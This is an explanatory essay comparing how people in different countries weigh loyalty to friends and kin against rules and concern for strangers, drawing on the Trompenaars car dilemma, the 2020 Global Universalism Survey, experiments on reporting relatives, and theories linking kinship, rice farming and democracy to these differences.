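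The car column is a poor measure of Confucian influence. Figures for South Korea, China, Japan and Singapore, which all have a Confucian inheritance, run from 37 to 69 per cent, and Venezuela and Nepal rank below all four. The driver is also a friend, whereas Confucius was talking about fathers and sons. Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner prefer a religious explanation, that Protestants learn to obey God's written law and Catholics expect allowances for their circumstances. But historically Catholic Ireland, at 92 per cent, is level with historically Protestant Sweden.

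### Does lying for a friend mean caring less about strangers?

Although the car question involves an injured pedestrian, it measures willingness to bend a rule for a friend, not concern for strangers. The second question mentions only the witness's oath and the friend, so a respondent could refuse to lie because perjury is a crime, without considering the pedestrian. Another might lie in court but still care enough about the pedestrian to pay the hospital bill.

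The question also leaves out how badly the pedestrian is hurt, so respondents may picture anything from a bruise to a death. In workshops, Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner found that universalists felt less obliged to help the friend as the injury grew worse, because a serious injury showed why the law mattered. Participants from more particularist cultures became somewhat more likely to support him, because he was in worse trouble.

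At one workshop, a British woman called Fiona said she couldn't answer without knowing the pedestrian's condition. Dominique, who worked for a French airline, thought the reason was obvious, since the friend had an absolute right to support if the pedestrian was badly hurt or dead. Fiona replied that for her it was the other way round.

Both had a point. A worse injury means a heavier penalty for the driver, so the lie helps him more. But a worse injury also gives the pedestrian a stronger claim to the truth, perhaps because compensation depends on it. Dominique considered only the penalty. The same difficulty arises with Shun, who carried his father out of reach of the law. The worse the father's crime, the more he needed his son's help, and the more the victim's family lost when Shun gave it.

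The reversal is interesting, but the evidence for it is weak. No counts are given, and a discussion in a training room is a poor way to find out what a nation thinks. Dominique's view may not be typical of France, since 73 per cent of French respondents sided with the rule when the question didn't mention an injury. Researchers could easily settle the matter by telling half the respondents that the pedestrian is bruised and the other half that he is dead.

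### Whose answers are these?

Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner collected their data from their training programmes and from 30 companies, including Shell, Philips and Motorola. By 1997 about 30,000 people had filled in their questionnaire. According to the book's opening chapter, about three-quarters were managers and the rest were administrative staff such as typists and secretaries. The sample included no farmers, pensioners or unemployed people.

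Surveying people with similar jobs makes it less likely that differences between Swiss and Venezuelan managers' answers come from their work. But a manager in a multinational company is probably more unusual in Nepal than in Switzerland, so the Nepalese figure may represent its country less well than the Swiss figure does.

The target was at least 100 people in each country. Even in a random sample of 100, a figure of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Chance could therefore explain the order of Argentina, Singapore and Japan, but it could not plausibly explain the gap between Switzerland and Venezuela. The publicity for *Did the Pedestrian Die?* (Trompenaars, 2003), which opens with the same dilemma, mentioned a database of 70,000 managers. Collecting more answers narrows the margin of error but doesn't make managers any more typical of their countries.

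### Hofstede's objection and the reply

Universalism is one of seven dimensions on which Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner compare cultures. The Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede, who had built a rival model from surveys of IBM employees, tested those dimensions in *Riding the Waves of Commerce* (1996). He applied factor analysis to their country figures from the first edition of 1993. This statistical method looks for a few underlying patterns behind many measurements. He could clearly confirm only two dimensions. One combined universalism with a measure of how far people keep work separate from the rest of their lives. Both correlated with individualism in his own model.

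If Hofstede was right, answers to the car question may reflect a much broader difference between countries, of which their attitude to rules is only one part. He also doubted the questionnaire's content validity, which is whether its questions properly cover what they are supposed to measure. He concluded that the data did not support the theory.

Hampden-Turner and Trompenaars published a response in the same journal in 1997. That year's edition of their book also has a statistical appendix by Peter Woolliams, a professor of systems management who had analysed the database. Woolliams mainly complains that Hofstede used answers to individual questions, whereas Trompenaars's scales combine several questions with different weights. He adds that two factors explain only about half of the variation, and that dimensions which overlap in most countries can be distinct in others, such as the Gulf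 states. He reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.71 for the combined universalism scale. This statistic rises towards 1 as people's answers to different questions agree more closely, and researchers commonly accept anything above 0.7.

Woolliams has a reasonable case that overlapping dimensions can still be worth keeping separate. His reply on content validity is weaker, because alpha shows only that answers to the questions correlate, which they can do even if the questions measure the wrong thing. His main complaint also counts against the way people usually cite the book. He warns that the percentage choosing the universalist answer to one question is not a country's position on the scale, but the famous figures for Switzerland and Venezuela are percentages of that kind.

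The questionnaire's design also weakens the claim that nationality matters most. Woolliams compared eight possible sources of difference, including religion, industry, age and gender, and found that country explained the most on every dimension. But he writes that the team kept redefining its combinations of questions to separate countries as sharply as possible, which will make nationality look important.

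### Other studies of managers

Smith, Dugan and Trompenaars (1996), in *National culture and the values of organizational employees*, studied 8,841 managers and employees in 43 countries, including large samples from formerly communist countries. They compared each country's average answers to questions about universalism, individualism and status, and mapped the countries by similarity. The map had three interpretable dimensions. The differences between countries were substantial and largely agreed with those in earlier surveys.

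This makes it unlikely that the national differences are just noise. It is not an independent check, though, since Trompenaars co-wrote the paper and the answers came from an earlier, smaller version of his database. Universalism was also less distinct from other dimensions in the analysis. Smith and colleagues describe one contrast between loyalty to a group and belonging to it for personal benefit, and another between conservative and egalitarian views of social obligation. Lying for a friend could reflect either contrast.

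A 47-nation study by Smith, Peterson and Schwartz, *Cultural Values, Sources of Guidance, and Their Relevance to Managerial Behavior*, compared national values with the sources managers turn to for guidance at work. Values predicted reliance on guidance that runs up and down a hierarchy well, but predicted reliance on colleagues of the same rank less well. A country's values may therefore not reliably predict how people there treat their friends. The study did not repeat the car question, and there appears to be no published replication of that question with representative samples of whole populations.

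### What can we say about a country or a person?

In the 1990s, managers and office staff in Switzerland, Canada and Sweden were much more likely to side with the rule in the car dilemma than those in Venezuela, South Korea and Russia. The insurance figures for these six countries differ in the same direction, but by less. These answers do not show that Venezuelans in general lie for their friends, or that they do so today, and they do not show what anyone would do in a real court.

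We can infer even less about any one person from these figures. At 47 per cent, the Chinese result is close to an even split, so knowing that a respondent was Chinese would hardly help anyone guess the answer. If we picked one Chinese and one American respondent at random, they would agree on the car question in about 47 per cent of cases. We could guess correctly for most Swiss respondents, but we could not identify the exceptions, and our guesses would be much less reliable on the insurance doctor question.

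Patterns among countries need not hold among the people who live in them. Assuming that they do is called the ecological fallacy. Even if countries with more universalists also have more individualists, a particular Canadian could be a firm individualist who would lie for her friend. Woolliams himself found that the correlations between dimensions were much lower among individuals than among country averages. Stouffer and Toby's students took the same course and mostly came from the same country, but they disagreed widely about what they owed their friends. More than a third of the South Koreans in the survey sided with the rule, so nationality alone can't show what a particular South Korean would do.

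## Do people in some countries care less about strangers?

The car dilemma doesn't measure how much people care about a stranger's welfare, because a witness can refuse to lie without caring about the pedestrian. A later survey came closer to measuring this by asking people in 60 countries to divide money between someone near to them and someone more distant. On average, the more distant person got about 26 per cent in China, India and Israel, and 46 per cent in Ethiopia. Because these figures measure how people weigh strangers against those closer to them, they don't show that a Chinese respondent cares less about strangers than an Ethiopian does.

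### The thousand-dollar question

The Global Universalism Survey was part of the 2020 World Poll, which the polling company Gallup runs in most of the world. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) analysed the answers of 63,788 people. The samples, of about 1,000 people in most countries, were nationally representative, so they included the farmers, pensioners and unemployed people missing from Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner's data. Interviewers telephoned respondents between September 2020 and February 2021, except in India and Pakistan, where they interviewed them in person.

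Respondents imagined that they had earned $1,000, or a comparable sum in local currency, and had to divide all of it between two other people with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from the respondent's own country. The other, depending on the question, was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, someone of the same religion or someone of the same ethnic background. Each respondent answered two of these five questions, picked at random. Everyone then divided another $1,000 between a stranger from their own country and a stranger from anywhere in the world.

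Respondents could not keep any of the money, so a selfish person had no reason to answer differently from a generous one. Both recipients had the same standard of living, so respondents could not justify an unequal split by saying that one was poorer.

Interviewers instead asked half of the respondents how they would divide the money if they did what they thought was morally right. The interviewers also told some of this group to assume that both recipients were equally good people.

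Cappelen and colleagues scored each answer from 0 (everything to the closer person) to 100 (everything to the more distant one), so an equal split scores 50. They averaged each respondent's answers about close people, then averaged that result with the answer about foreigners. The final figure, "composite universalism", measures universalism about concern, not about rules.

### Who got the money?

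The closer person received about 63 per cent of the money overall. Half of all decisions were equal splits, and in 15 per cent the closer person got everything. About a quarter of respondents split the money equally every time.

Respondents favoured family most in 55 of the 60 countries, and friends came second in 42 countries. They were less partial to people of their own religion or ethnic group, most of whom are strangers to them. This order resembles the one Mencius described, but it holds in many countries that Confucian thought never reached.

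Countries differed more in how strongly people favoured those close to them. Respondents in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America were generally the most even-handed, and those in Western Europe, North America and Australia were also fairly even-handed. Scores were lower in East Asia, South Asia and Eastern Europe, and China came last. Confucian influence can't explain the ranking by itself, because Israel and India scored nearly as low as China, and South Korea, which also has a long Confucian tradition, ranked above Germany and France.

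The composite score also combines love of family, such as preferring a brother to a stranger, with something more like patriotism, such as preferring an unknown compatriot to an unknown foreigner. Across individuals, the two correlate at only 0.32. East Asians were relatively even-handed when both recipients were compatriots, while Western Europeans were relatively even-handed when one was a foreigner. China's place at the bottom is therefore a poor guide to how Chinese people treat a neighbour compared with a cousin, which is closer to what Confucians and Mohists argued about.

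People in richer countries gave slightly less to the more distant person, although many cultural psychologists had expected rich Western countries to be unusually universalist. The correlation with national income is −0.24, which is weak enough that chance might explain it. It is stronger, at −0.43, for choices between a close person and a compatriot, and close to zero for choices between a compatriot and a foreigner.

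A respondent's country accounts for 8.4 per cent of the variation in composite scores. Knowing people's countries would reduce the typical error in guessing their scores by only about 4 per cent. The true influence of country is probably somewhat larger, because most people answered just three questions and careless answers get counted as personal differences. Even so, most of the disagreement about strangers is between people who live in the same country.

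Age and sex also matter, but only slightly. On average, 80-year-olds gave the more distant person 4.7 percentage points less than 20-year-olds did, and men gave about 2 points less than women. Education had no consistent effect. Graduates were more even-handed than their compatriots in rich Western countries, but less even-handed in poorer countries.

### Do people think they ought to favour family?

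People often fall short of their own standards, so someone might favour a brother while believing that an equal split would be better. Respondents who heard the moral wording, which tests for this, gave the closer person only 0.6 percentage points less than respondents who did not hear it. Telling respondents to assume that both recipients were good people made no clear difference.

On average, then, people seem to approve of the partiality they show. Country averages under the two wordings are almost perfectly correlated (0.96), so most of the gap between China and Ethiopia reflects a difference in what people there consider right. Each respondent heard only one wording, so nobody could adjust a second answer to match the first.

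But "morally right" is ambiguous. A woman who says it is right to give her brother $700 may think she owes him the extra money, or only that she is free to give it. Graded love requires the first view, at least about parents, while a Mohist who accepted unequal help could agree with the second.

### From shares of money to weights

Cappelen and colleagues use a simple model to turn a division of money into a measure of concern. Suppose Lin gives weight *a* to her friend's welfare and weight *b* to a stranger's. She has one pot of money, of which the friend gets a share *x* and the stranger gets 1 − *x*. The model assumes that money benefits people logarithmically, so each doubling of the amount adds the same benefit and an extra dollar does less good the more someone has. Lin then chooses *x* to make this total as large as possible:

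*a* × ln(*x*) + *b* × ln(1 − *x*)

She should keep moving money towards her friend until the last dollar does the same weighted good on either side. That happens when *a*/*x* = *b*/(1 − *x*), which gives:

*x* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The friend's share equals the friend's weight divided by the sum of both weights, so the ratio of the weights equals the ratio of the shares. China's split of 74 to 26 implies that the closer person counts for about 2.8 times as much as the more distant one (74 ÷ 26). Ethiopia's split of 54 to 46 implies about 1.2 times as much.

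These ratios depend heavily on the logarithm. If extra money loses its value faster, so that tripling what someone has makes the next dollar worth a ninth as much instead of a third, the Chinese ratio rises from 2.8 to about 8. The formula also treats the gift as everything the recipient has. If both recipients already had $10,000 and the logarithm applied to their total wealth, giving $740 to one and $260 to the other would imply a ratio of only 1.05. Respondents would rank in the same order from most to least partial in each case, but the 2.8 for China is an estimate that depends on these assumptions, not a direct measurement.

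The Chinese figure describes a typical Chinese person even less well. In a country of two people, suppose one splits $1,000 equally, a ratio of 1, and the other gives $980 to the closer person and $20 to the stranger, a ratio of 49. Their average split is 74 to 26, a ratio of about 2.8, which is far from either person's ratio and from the average of the two, 25. Real populations are less extreme, but half of all decisions in the survey were equal splits, so a national average will describe many people badly. The Chinese figure also combines answers about relatives, neighbours and foreigners, so it doesn't show how much weight people give to a mother or to anyone else in particular.

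### Imaginary money and reversed answers

People may divide imaginary money more fairly than they would real money. In an earlier American study, though, people's hypothetical divisions correlated strongly with their choices when the money was real, and those who divided evenly gave less to local organisations and more to national and international ones. Nobody has run the same checks in most of the other countries.

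The best worldwide check is a question about whether respondents had helped a stranger in the past month. People who split the money equally were about 6 percentage points more likely to say yes than people who gave the closer person everything. Across countries, composite scores correlate with helping strangers at 0.36. Both links are in the expected direction but modest. Policy opinions provide some further support, since people who gave more to foreigners also more strongly favored their government helping the poor abroad. That link is much weaker in poorer countries.

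The equal living standards make the answers easier to interpret but less useful for real decisions. Someone who favours a cousin over an equally comfortable stranger might still give the whole $1,000 to a stranger who had no food. The survey leaves out this kind of case, where graded love and equal concern most need testing. Many families also pool their money, so a respondent may have expected to benefit from a gift to a relative despite the rule against keeping any.

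The researchers also changed some of the answers. In 11 per cent of decisions, respondents gave more to the more distant person. Among these respondents, those who gave more to strangers were less likely to say they had recently helped one. Cappelen and colleagues concluded that many had misunderstood the question or that interviewers had recorded the amounts the wrong way round. They reversed the answers of 4,328 people, 6.8 per cent of the sample, who had consistently favoured the more distant person. The most common pattern in this group was to give that person everything each time, which the change turned into giving everything to the closer person.

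There is good evidence that respondents were confused, but the correction must also have reversed the answers of a few who sincerely favored strangers. This makes little difference to the main results, which are very similar in the original data. The results are also nearly identical if the researchers drop the respondents whose answers were reversed and balance the sample by dropping an equal number of people with mirror-image scores.

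### Does a small share mean little care?

The formula uses only the ratio of the two weights, so a person's overall level of concern doesn't affect the result. Suppose Mei gives her own welfare a weight of 1, her sister's 0.84 and a stranger's 0.3. Tom also gives his own welfare a weight of 1, but gives his sister's 0.12 and a stranger's 0.1. Mei would divide the money 74 to 26 and Tom about 54 to 46, so Tom looks more universalist, even though Mei cares three times as much about the stranger as he does. In practice, she might send money to flood victims while he donates nothing.

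In *How development and culture shape intuitions about prosocial obligations*, Marshall, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2022) asked 1,140 children and adults, including people in Japan, India, Uganda, Germany and the United States, who is obliged to help a person in need. Participants in Japan, India and Uganda had a broader sense of obligation than those in Germany and the United States. But in the Global Universalism Survey, respondents in Japan, India and Uganda gave the more distant person a smaller share than Germans and Americans did. Both results can be true if people in those three countries think they owe something to strangers but much more to their families.

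The comparison is loose because the two studies asked different people different questions, and participants in some countries may have pictured a "stranger" as a member of their own community. But it is a good reason not to interpret China's or India's low score as indifference.

Marshall and colleagues also found that younger children tended to say everyone should help, while older children and adults expected more of parents than of friends, and more of friends than of strangers. This fits poorly with the Confucian view that concern starts with parents and spreads outwards, although a five-year-old can say that strangers ought to help without feeling much for strangers herself.

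### Bending a rule and dividing money

If the car dilemma and the money task measured the same thing, countries should come out in roughly the same order on both. Some do. China is low on both and the United States fairly high. Others move a long way:

| Country | Universalist in the car dilemma (%) | Place in the money task (1 = most to the distant person, 60 = least) |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 97 | 33 |
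| United States | 93 | 19 |
| Germany | 87 | 42 |
| Hungary | 85 | 47 |
| Brazil | 79 | 5 |
| Nigeria | 73 | 3 |
| Japan | 68 | 49 |
| India | 54 | 58 |
| China | 47 | 60 |
| South Korea | 37 | 35 |
| Venezuela | 32 | 23 |

Switzerland ranked first in the car dilemma and Venezuela last, but Venezuelans gave the more distant person slightly more of the money than the Swiss did. Across the 24 countries with results for both measures, the rank correlation is about 0.4.

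That number can't prove that the questions measure different things, since even the car and insurance dilemmas, which both concern rules, correlate at only about 0.5. The samples also differ, since one covers managers and office staff in the 1990s and the other covers whole populations in 2020. The difference between the questions is clearer in the decisions people faced. A witness who lies for a friend breaks an oath, but a respondent who gives a friend $740 breaks no rule and takes nothing that belonged to the stranger.

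### Helping a cousin or a stranger

Neither task shows what people think of someone who chooses differently from them. *What We Owe to Family* (McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2020) investigated this in five experiments with Americans. In one story, John helps a woman who is moving in down the hall carry her furniture. She is either a stranger or a cousin he has not seen or spoken to in years. In other versions both are moving in, and John helps only one.

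In the first experiment, 209 people read eight stories of this kind and rated how good the helper was, from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good):

| What the helper did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Helped a stranger, with nobody else to help | 6.27 |
| Helped a relative, with nobody else to help | 6.07 |
| Helped a relative instead of a stranger | 5.35 |
| Helped a stranger instead of a relative | 4.91 |

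A man who helped a stranger earned slightly more praise when no relative needed him, presumably because he was doing more than he had to. When a relative did need him, participants judged him less favorably for the same help and trusted him less. But the rating of 4.91 is still above the midpoint of 4, so they thought he was a good man with the wrong priorities.

The lower rating for passing over a relative appeared in all five experiments. The extra praise for helping strangers was clear in the first two experiments and in an analysis that pooled all the data, but not in the last three experiments, which used everyday stories.

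McManus and colleagues also tested people who helped nobody. In one version, John leaves his cousin to move her own furniture while he plays video games. In the fourth experiment, which used a nine-point scale with a midpoint of 5, people who neglected a relative this way scored 4.28, those who neglected a stranger scored 4.80, and those who helped a stranger instead of a relative scored 5.80. Participants therefore thought a relative had a stronger claim to help, but they preferred helping the wrong person to helping nobody.

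The preference for family reversed when the helper's job required impartiality. In one story, Debbie, a professor, gets emails from two students who want to meet her on their only day off, and one is her cousin's daughter. On a seven-point scale, participants rated people in roles like Debbie's 4.65 when they helped the unrelated person and 4.30 when they helped the relative. In the same experiment's everyday stories, helpers scored 4.56 for helping the unrelated person and 5.33 for helping the relative. These Americans judged helpers by their role. One reading of the *Book of Rites* draws a similar distinction, in which a son may put kindness first but a magistrate must put duty first.

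Kinship mattered even though the favours were small and the relatives distant. It would probably matter more for a mother. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that we should value strangers and loved ones far more equally than most of us do, but when his mother had Alzheimer's disease, he spent more on her care than his arguments allowed. He said that "it is different when it's your mother".

### Would you report your brother?

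Lee and Holyoak (2019), in *But he's my brother*, asked Americans about a modern case similar to that of the stolen sheep. Participants imagined witnessing a possible crime. They had seen a policeman a few blocks back and could report it to him. In one story, a man in a red cap argues with a drunken man and both disappear into an alley. When the participant gets there, the drunken man is on the ground, groaning. The man in the cap may have attacked him or acted in self-defense. Half of the participants were told that the man in the cap was a stranger, and half that he was their brother.

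The 169 people in this first experiment rated on a six-point scale how strongly they believed that the man had committed a crime. Their ratings averaged 2.83 for a brother and 4.19 for a stranger. They also judged the brother's behaviour less unethical and were much less willing to report him, with averages of 2.57 for a brother and 4.41 for a stranger.

In Lee and Holyoak's second experiment, the stories made the man's guilt clear. The 327 participants judged a brother's crime to be just as unethical as a stranger's, but they were still less willing to report the brother. Their average willingness to report was 3.44 for a brother, between "guess not" and "guess so", and 4.93 for a stranger, close to "probably". A third experiment, with 341 people, produced the same pattern.

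When the facts were unclear, family loyalty affected what people believed had happened. When the facts were clear, people admitted that their brother had done wrong but hesitated to hand him over. That response is close to what Confucius approved of, if *yin* means silence. It is also compatible with the strict American answers to the car dilemma, since a person can decline to inform on a brother and still refuse to lie for a friend under oath.

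These experiments also provide some evidence on whether a worse injury weakens a friend's claim to protection, as Fiona argued in the workshop, or strengthens it, as Dominique argued. Participants were more willing to report a serious crime than a minor one, and this was as true of brothers as of strangers, which supports Fiona. But in the second experiment they found the decision about a brother harder when his crime was serious (3.23 on a five-point scale, against 2.46 for a minor one). The heavier penalty that worried Dominique may have made people hesitate without changing their decision. All the participants were American, so the experiments can't show how people would answer in countries where more respondents side with the friend.

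### Chinese, Indian and American judgments

The psychologists Joan Miller and David Bersoff compared two countries more directly in 1992. They gave Indians and Americans situations in which justice conflicted with a responsibility to another person, such as a friend. Most Indians put the personal responsibility first, while most Americans put justice first. This fits how the two countries compare in the car dilemma and the money task, but it is one comparison from more than thirty years ago.

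In *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* (2025), researchers at Wuhan University asked 301 Chinese and 273 American participants to judge 24 kinds of wrongdoing, such as hurting someone's feelings without apologising or eating more than a fair share of a meal. The wrongdoer was the participant's parent, superior or colleague, or a salesperson. Chinese participants judged superiors, colleagues and salespeople more harshly than Americans did, but parents more leniently. Overall, the relationship affected Chinese participants' judgments more than Americans'.

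This is evidence of particularism, because participants judged the same act as worse or better depending on who did it. But it does not show whether they would help relatives at a stranger's expense, because the participant is the parent's victim, and forgiving a mother who has been unfair to you harms no one else. A son could forgive his father for everything he did to him and still report him for stealing a sheep.

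The American participants were also on average 16 years older than the Chinese participants, so age may explain part of the difference. The researchers report the same confidence interval, −0.34 to −0.13, for the gap between parents and superiors in an earlier study, which used a seven-point scale, and for the gap between parents and salespeople in this study, which used a hundred-point scale. At least one is probably a mistake. If the figure for the hundred-point scale is right, the average gap between parents and salespeople is tiny.

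Differences within China may be as important as those between China and the United States. *Do Chinese Traditional and Modern Cultures Affect Young Adults' Moral Priorities?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) found that young people who strongly endorsed traditional Chinese culture put relationships before justice. Sixth Tone's *The Other Side of the Tracks* (2019) illustrates this choice with the story of Wang Jing, who is rushing from Beijing to Shanghai to be an official witness at her best friend's wedding. Someone has stolen her wallet and ticket, and the man beside her on the bench has dropped his own ticket without noticing. If she takes it, she gets to the wedding and he may be stranded.

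Hu and colleagues then tried to change students' answers by showing them images of traditional or modern China beforehand. The images had no effect, so the study can't show that traditional culture causes people to put relationships first. Perhaps people who already care most about their friends and families find traditional sayings more appealing. The samples were also small, with a large majority of women, so they may not represent even Beijing's students well.

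## Why do societies differ, and does the cause justify the difference?

Showing students a few pictures of traditional China did not change their moral priorities, but growing up in a clan or under a dictatorship might. Social scientists have proposed three main reasons why people in some societies favour those close to them more than people elsewhere do: tight kinship, farming that relied on shared irrigation, and little experience of democracy. There is some evidence for each, but even a complete explanation would not show whether people are right to favour their kin.

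### Cousin marriage and the medieval Church

Kinship tightness is how far a society is organised around extended families and lineages. Where people farm, trade and defend themselves alongside relatives, loyalty to relatives pays better than fairness to outsiders. The economist Benjamin Enke is one of several researchers who have argued that this shaped people's morals. His *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems* (2019) supplies a measure of how tight extended families were among the ancestors of today's populations. Cappelen and colleagues compared this measure and several others with countries' scores in the Global Universalism Survey:

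| Feature of the country | Correlation with universalism | Correlation among countries of similar income |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral kinship tightness | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| Cousin marriage today | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| Share of Christians | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Ancestral irrigation | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| Democracy | 0.22 | 0.42 |

A negative number means that people in countries with more of the feature gave less to the more distant person. The first figure for kinship tightness could be due to chance, so that result depends on adjusting for income. That adjustment is questionable because family systems may affect how rich a country becomes.

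In *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019) argue that Europe has loose kinship because the Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, broke up its clans during the Middle Ages. The Church forbade marriage between relatives, eventually as far as sixth cousins, and opposed polygamy, adoption and arranged marriage. By 1500, much of Europe lived in small households formed by a married couple. People who could no longer depend on a clan had to learn to deal with strangers.

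Schulz and colleagues tested this in three ways, one of which was to compare countries. The number of centuries a country spent under the Western Church correlates at 0.63 with a scale that combines 17 measures, such as individualism and trust in strangers. One measure is the number of parking tickets that United Nations diplomats in New York left unpaid while they had immunity. Another is the car dilemma, but its link with kinship was not statistically significant, perhaps because most of the data came from European countries with similar family systems.

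They also compared regions within European countries. In the Italian provinces with the most cousin marriage, fewer than 30 per cent of people used cheques, compared with more than 60 per cent where it was almost absent. Doubling the rate of cousin marriage was associated with about 8 fewer bags of donated blood per 1,000 people, against an average of 28. The blood donation result holds after allowing for the borders of the old southern kingdoms, so it is not simply a difference between northern and southern Italy.

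Finally, they compared adults who had grown up in the same European country but whose mothers came from different parts of the world. Those whose mothers came from countries with tighter kinship were less trusting of strangers. The schools and courts they grew up with can't easily explain this, because they were in the same country, so they probably learned some of it at home. The effect is small, however. An increase of one standard deviation in kinship tightness went with a decrease in trust of about a tenth of a standard deviation.

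### Rice and irrigation

Paddy rice took about twice as much labour as wheat before modern machinery, according to *Relationship between rice farming and polygenic scores*. Rice farmers often shared irrigation systems, and sometimes had to flood and drain their fields at the same time as their neighbours. A farmer therefore depended much more on his neighbours than on strangers, and could lose his crop if he fell out with them.

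The best evidence that farming can cause partiality comes from two state farms in China, where the government assigned people almost at random to grow rice on one and wheat on the other. *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic* (Talhelm and Dong, 2024) found that the rice farmers favored friends over strangers more than the wheat farmers did. Because the farmers had not chosen their crop and the farms were otherwise nearly identical, climate and ancient history are unlikely to explain the result. But there were only two farms, and an unnoticed difference between them, such as how their managers treated people, could have had the same effect.

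The difference also appeared within a single generation. If that is typical, people's partiality may depend as much on how they live now as on what their ancestors did.

### Experience of democracy

Choosing leaders together may weaken divisions between groups and encourage people to treat their fellow citizens alike. Among countries with similar incomes, the more democratic ones score higher on universalism, but democracies differ from dictatorships in many other ways. Cappelen and colleagues therefore made two comparisons within countries.

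The first comparison was between age groups. Suppose one country became a democracy forty years ago and another lost its democracy in a coup. Young people have spent a larger share of their lives in a democracy than their elders in the first country, and a smaller share in the second. If democracy makes people more universalist, the young should score higher relative to the old in the first country than in the second. Neither a country's general culture nor the usual effects of age can explain such a pattern. The researchers found the pattern, but it was modest. A lifetime in a full democracy, compared with a lifetime under the harshest dictatorship, was associated with giving about $38 more of the $1,000 to the more distant person.

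The second comparison was between 2,741 migrants, since people who now live in the same country may have left very different governments. Migrants from more democratic countries were more even-handed between people close to them and other residents of their new country, but not clearly so between those residents and foreigners. One weakness is that people who flee a dictatorship may differ from people who leave a democracy for a better job.

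The researchers had not registered these analyses in advance, and the link between exposure to democracy and universalism is statistically significant only when they correct the data by reversing some respondents' answers. Cappelen and colleagues call their evidence tentative, which seems right.

### Are neighbouring countries separate cases?

Comparisons between countries can be misleading. *Neighbours and relatives* gives the example that countries with more IKEA stores have won more Nobel prizes. Both the stores and the prizes are concentrated in northern Europe, and counting each country there as a separate case makes a coincidence look like a pattern. Kinship, religion and farming cluster in the same way, because neighbouring peoples copy each other and related peoples inherit the same customs.

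Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, measured the problem by simulating data in which two features of countries had no effect on each other. When neighbours strongly resembled each other, ordinary methods found a false link up to 77 per cent of the time, instead of the expected 5 per cent. Conley standard errors, the correction Schulz and colleagues had used, still found one more than 40 per cent of the time. When Claessens and colleagues reanalysed twelve published correlations between countries with better controls, six were compatible with no link.

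Passmore and Watts, in *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, applied a similar test to the theory about the Church. In the original analysis, each extra century under the Western Church was associated with kinship that was 0.24 standard deviations looser. Passmore and Watts got 0.23 when they repeated the analysis, but the figure fell to 0.06 when they used a family tree of languages to account for shared ancestry. They also question the direction of causation, because the measure of exposure counts only years when the Church's marriage rules were in force, and rulers of societies with loose kinship may have been more willing to adopt those rules. Monogamy, which the Church promoted, was probably common in Europe thousands of years earlier.

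Such controls can also remove too much. *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025), a reply to this line of criticism, warns that applying them by default can introduce bias. For example, if the Church's rules spread mainly among peoples with related languages, controlling for everything those peoples share may remove part of the rules' effect.

Comparisons within countries are safer, but their cases are still not fully independent. Neighbouring Italian provinces resemble each other, and so do the countries that immigrants' mothers came from. The Chinese farm comparison avoids this problem but covers only two farms. These studies make it likely that family systems and farming have some influence on how people treat strangers. They do not show how much either contributes to the gap between China and Ethiopia, or between Venezuela and Switzerland.

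### Is it reasonable to rely on kin where courts fail?

Sometimes the cause of a habit is also a good reason for it. A woman may rely on her relatives because the courts in her country don't work, and she may be right to.

The theorem of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in 1956, supports her. According to the theorem, if an ideal outcome requires several conditions and one is missing, keeping the others is not necessarily best and may make things worse. For example, competition is usually better than monopoly. But if a monopolist pollutes a river and nobody can stop the pollution, breaking up the monopoly may increase production and poison more fish.

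In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) applies the theorem to moral rules. Evading tax is clearly wrong where the money pays for public services, but less clearly so where officials steal it. The rule that the best candidate should get the job may likewise depend on courts that enforce contracts.

Take a shopkeeper, Rosa, who needs someone to run her second shop. A stranger is the better manager, but Rosa's cousin is less likely to run off with $12,000 of stock, because his mother and uncles would hear about it. Suppose the figures for one year are as follows:

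| | Stranger | Cousin |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before any theft | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Chance of theft | 25% | 5% |
| Average profit if courts recover nothing | $7,000 | $7,400 |
| Average profit if courts recover everything | $10,000 | $8,000 |

In this example, Rosa does better with her cousin when there are no courts, but she does better with the stranger once courts recover more than a sixth of what thieves take. The case for hiring kin can therefore disappear long before a country has a model legal system.

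The same reasoning applies where there is no welfare system. A son who divides his money equally between his own parents and other people's may leave his parents hungry, since nobody else is likely to support them. *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019) reports that the economist Jonathan Beauchamp, who worked on the study of the Church, denies that looser kinship is better. He says there are trade-offs; for example, tight families provide a financial safety net. But orphans and childless old people, whom the Mohists wanted to protect, lack that safety net.

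This argument supports less partiality than it first seems to. Rosa hires her cousin because she can trust him, and she would have the same reason to hire a stranger whom a reliable friend had vouched for. She need not think that her cousin's welfare matters more. The results of the money task, in which nobody had to trust a stranger with anything, fit this distinction between trusting people and caring about them. If bad institutions made people care less about strangers, we might expect respondents in the poorest countries to be the least even-handed, but those in sub-Saharan Africa were among the most even-handed.

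The argument is also weak for public jobs. If Rosa ran the tax office, her cousin's loyalty to her would not protect the public and could make it easier for the two of them to steal. And the theorem shows only that breaking a rule may be better when institutions fail, so someone who wants to break one still has to show that it would be better in that particular case.

### Does relying on kin keep courts weak?

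The main reply is that Rosa's choice helps preserve the conditions that justify it. If every shopkeeper hires cousins, few need courts to enforce contracts, so few will pay or campaign for better courts. Honest strangers never get the chance to build a reputation. And if judges also put family first, a shopkeeper who sues a thief may lose because the thief is the judge's nephew.

The evidence is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Italians in provinces with more cousin marriage borrow more from family and friends and less from banks. They may avoid banks because they have always relied on family, or rely on family because the local banks are bad. People in less universalist societies also trust insiders much more than outsiders. Among countries of similar income, the correlation between universalism and this gap in trust is −0.64. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that universalism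 and political and economic conditions develop together, so each may influence the other.

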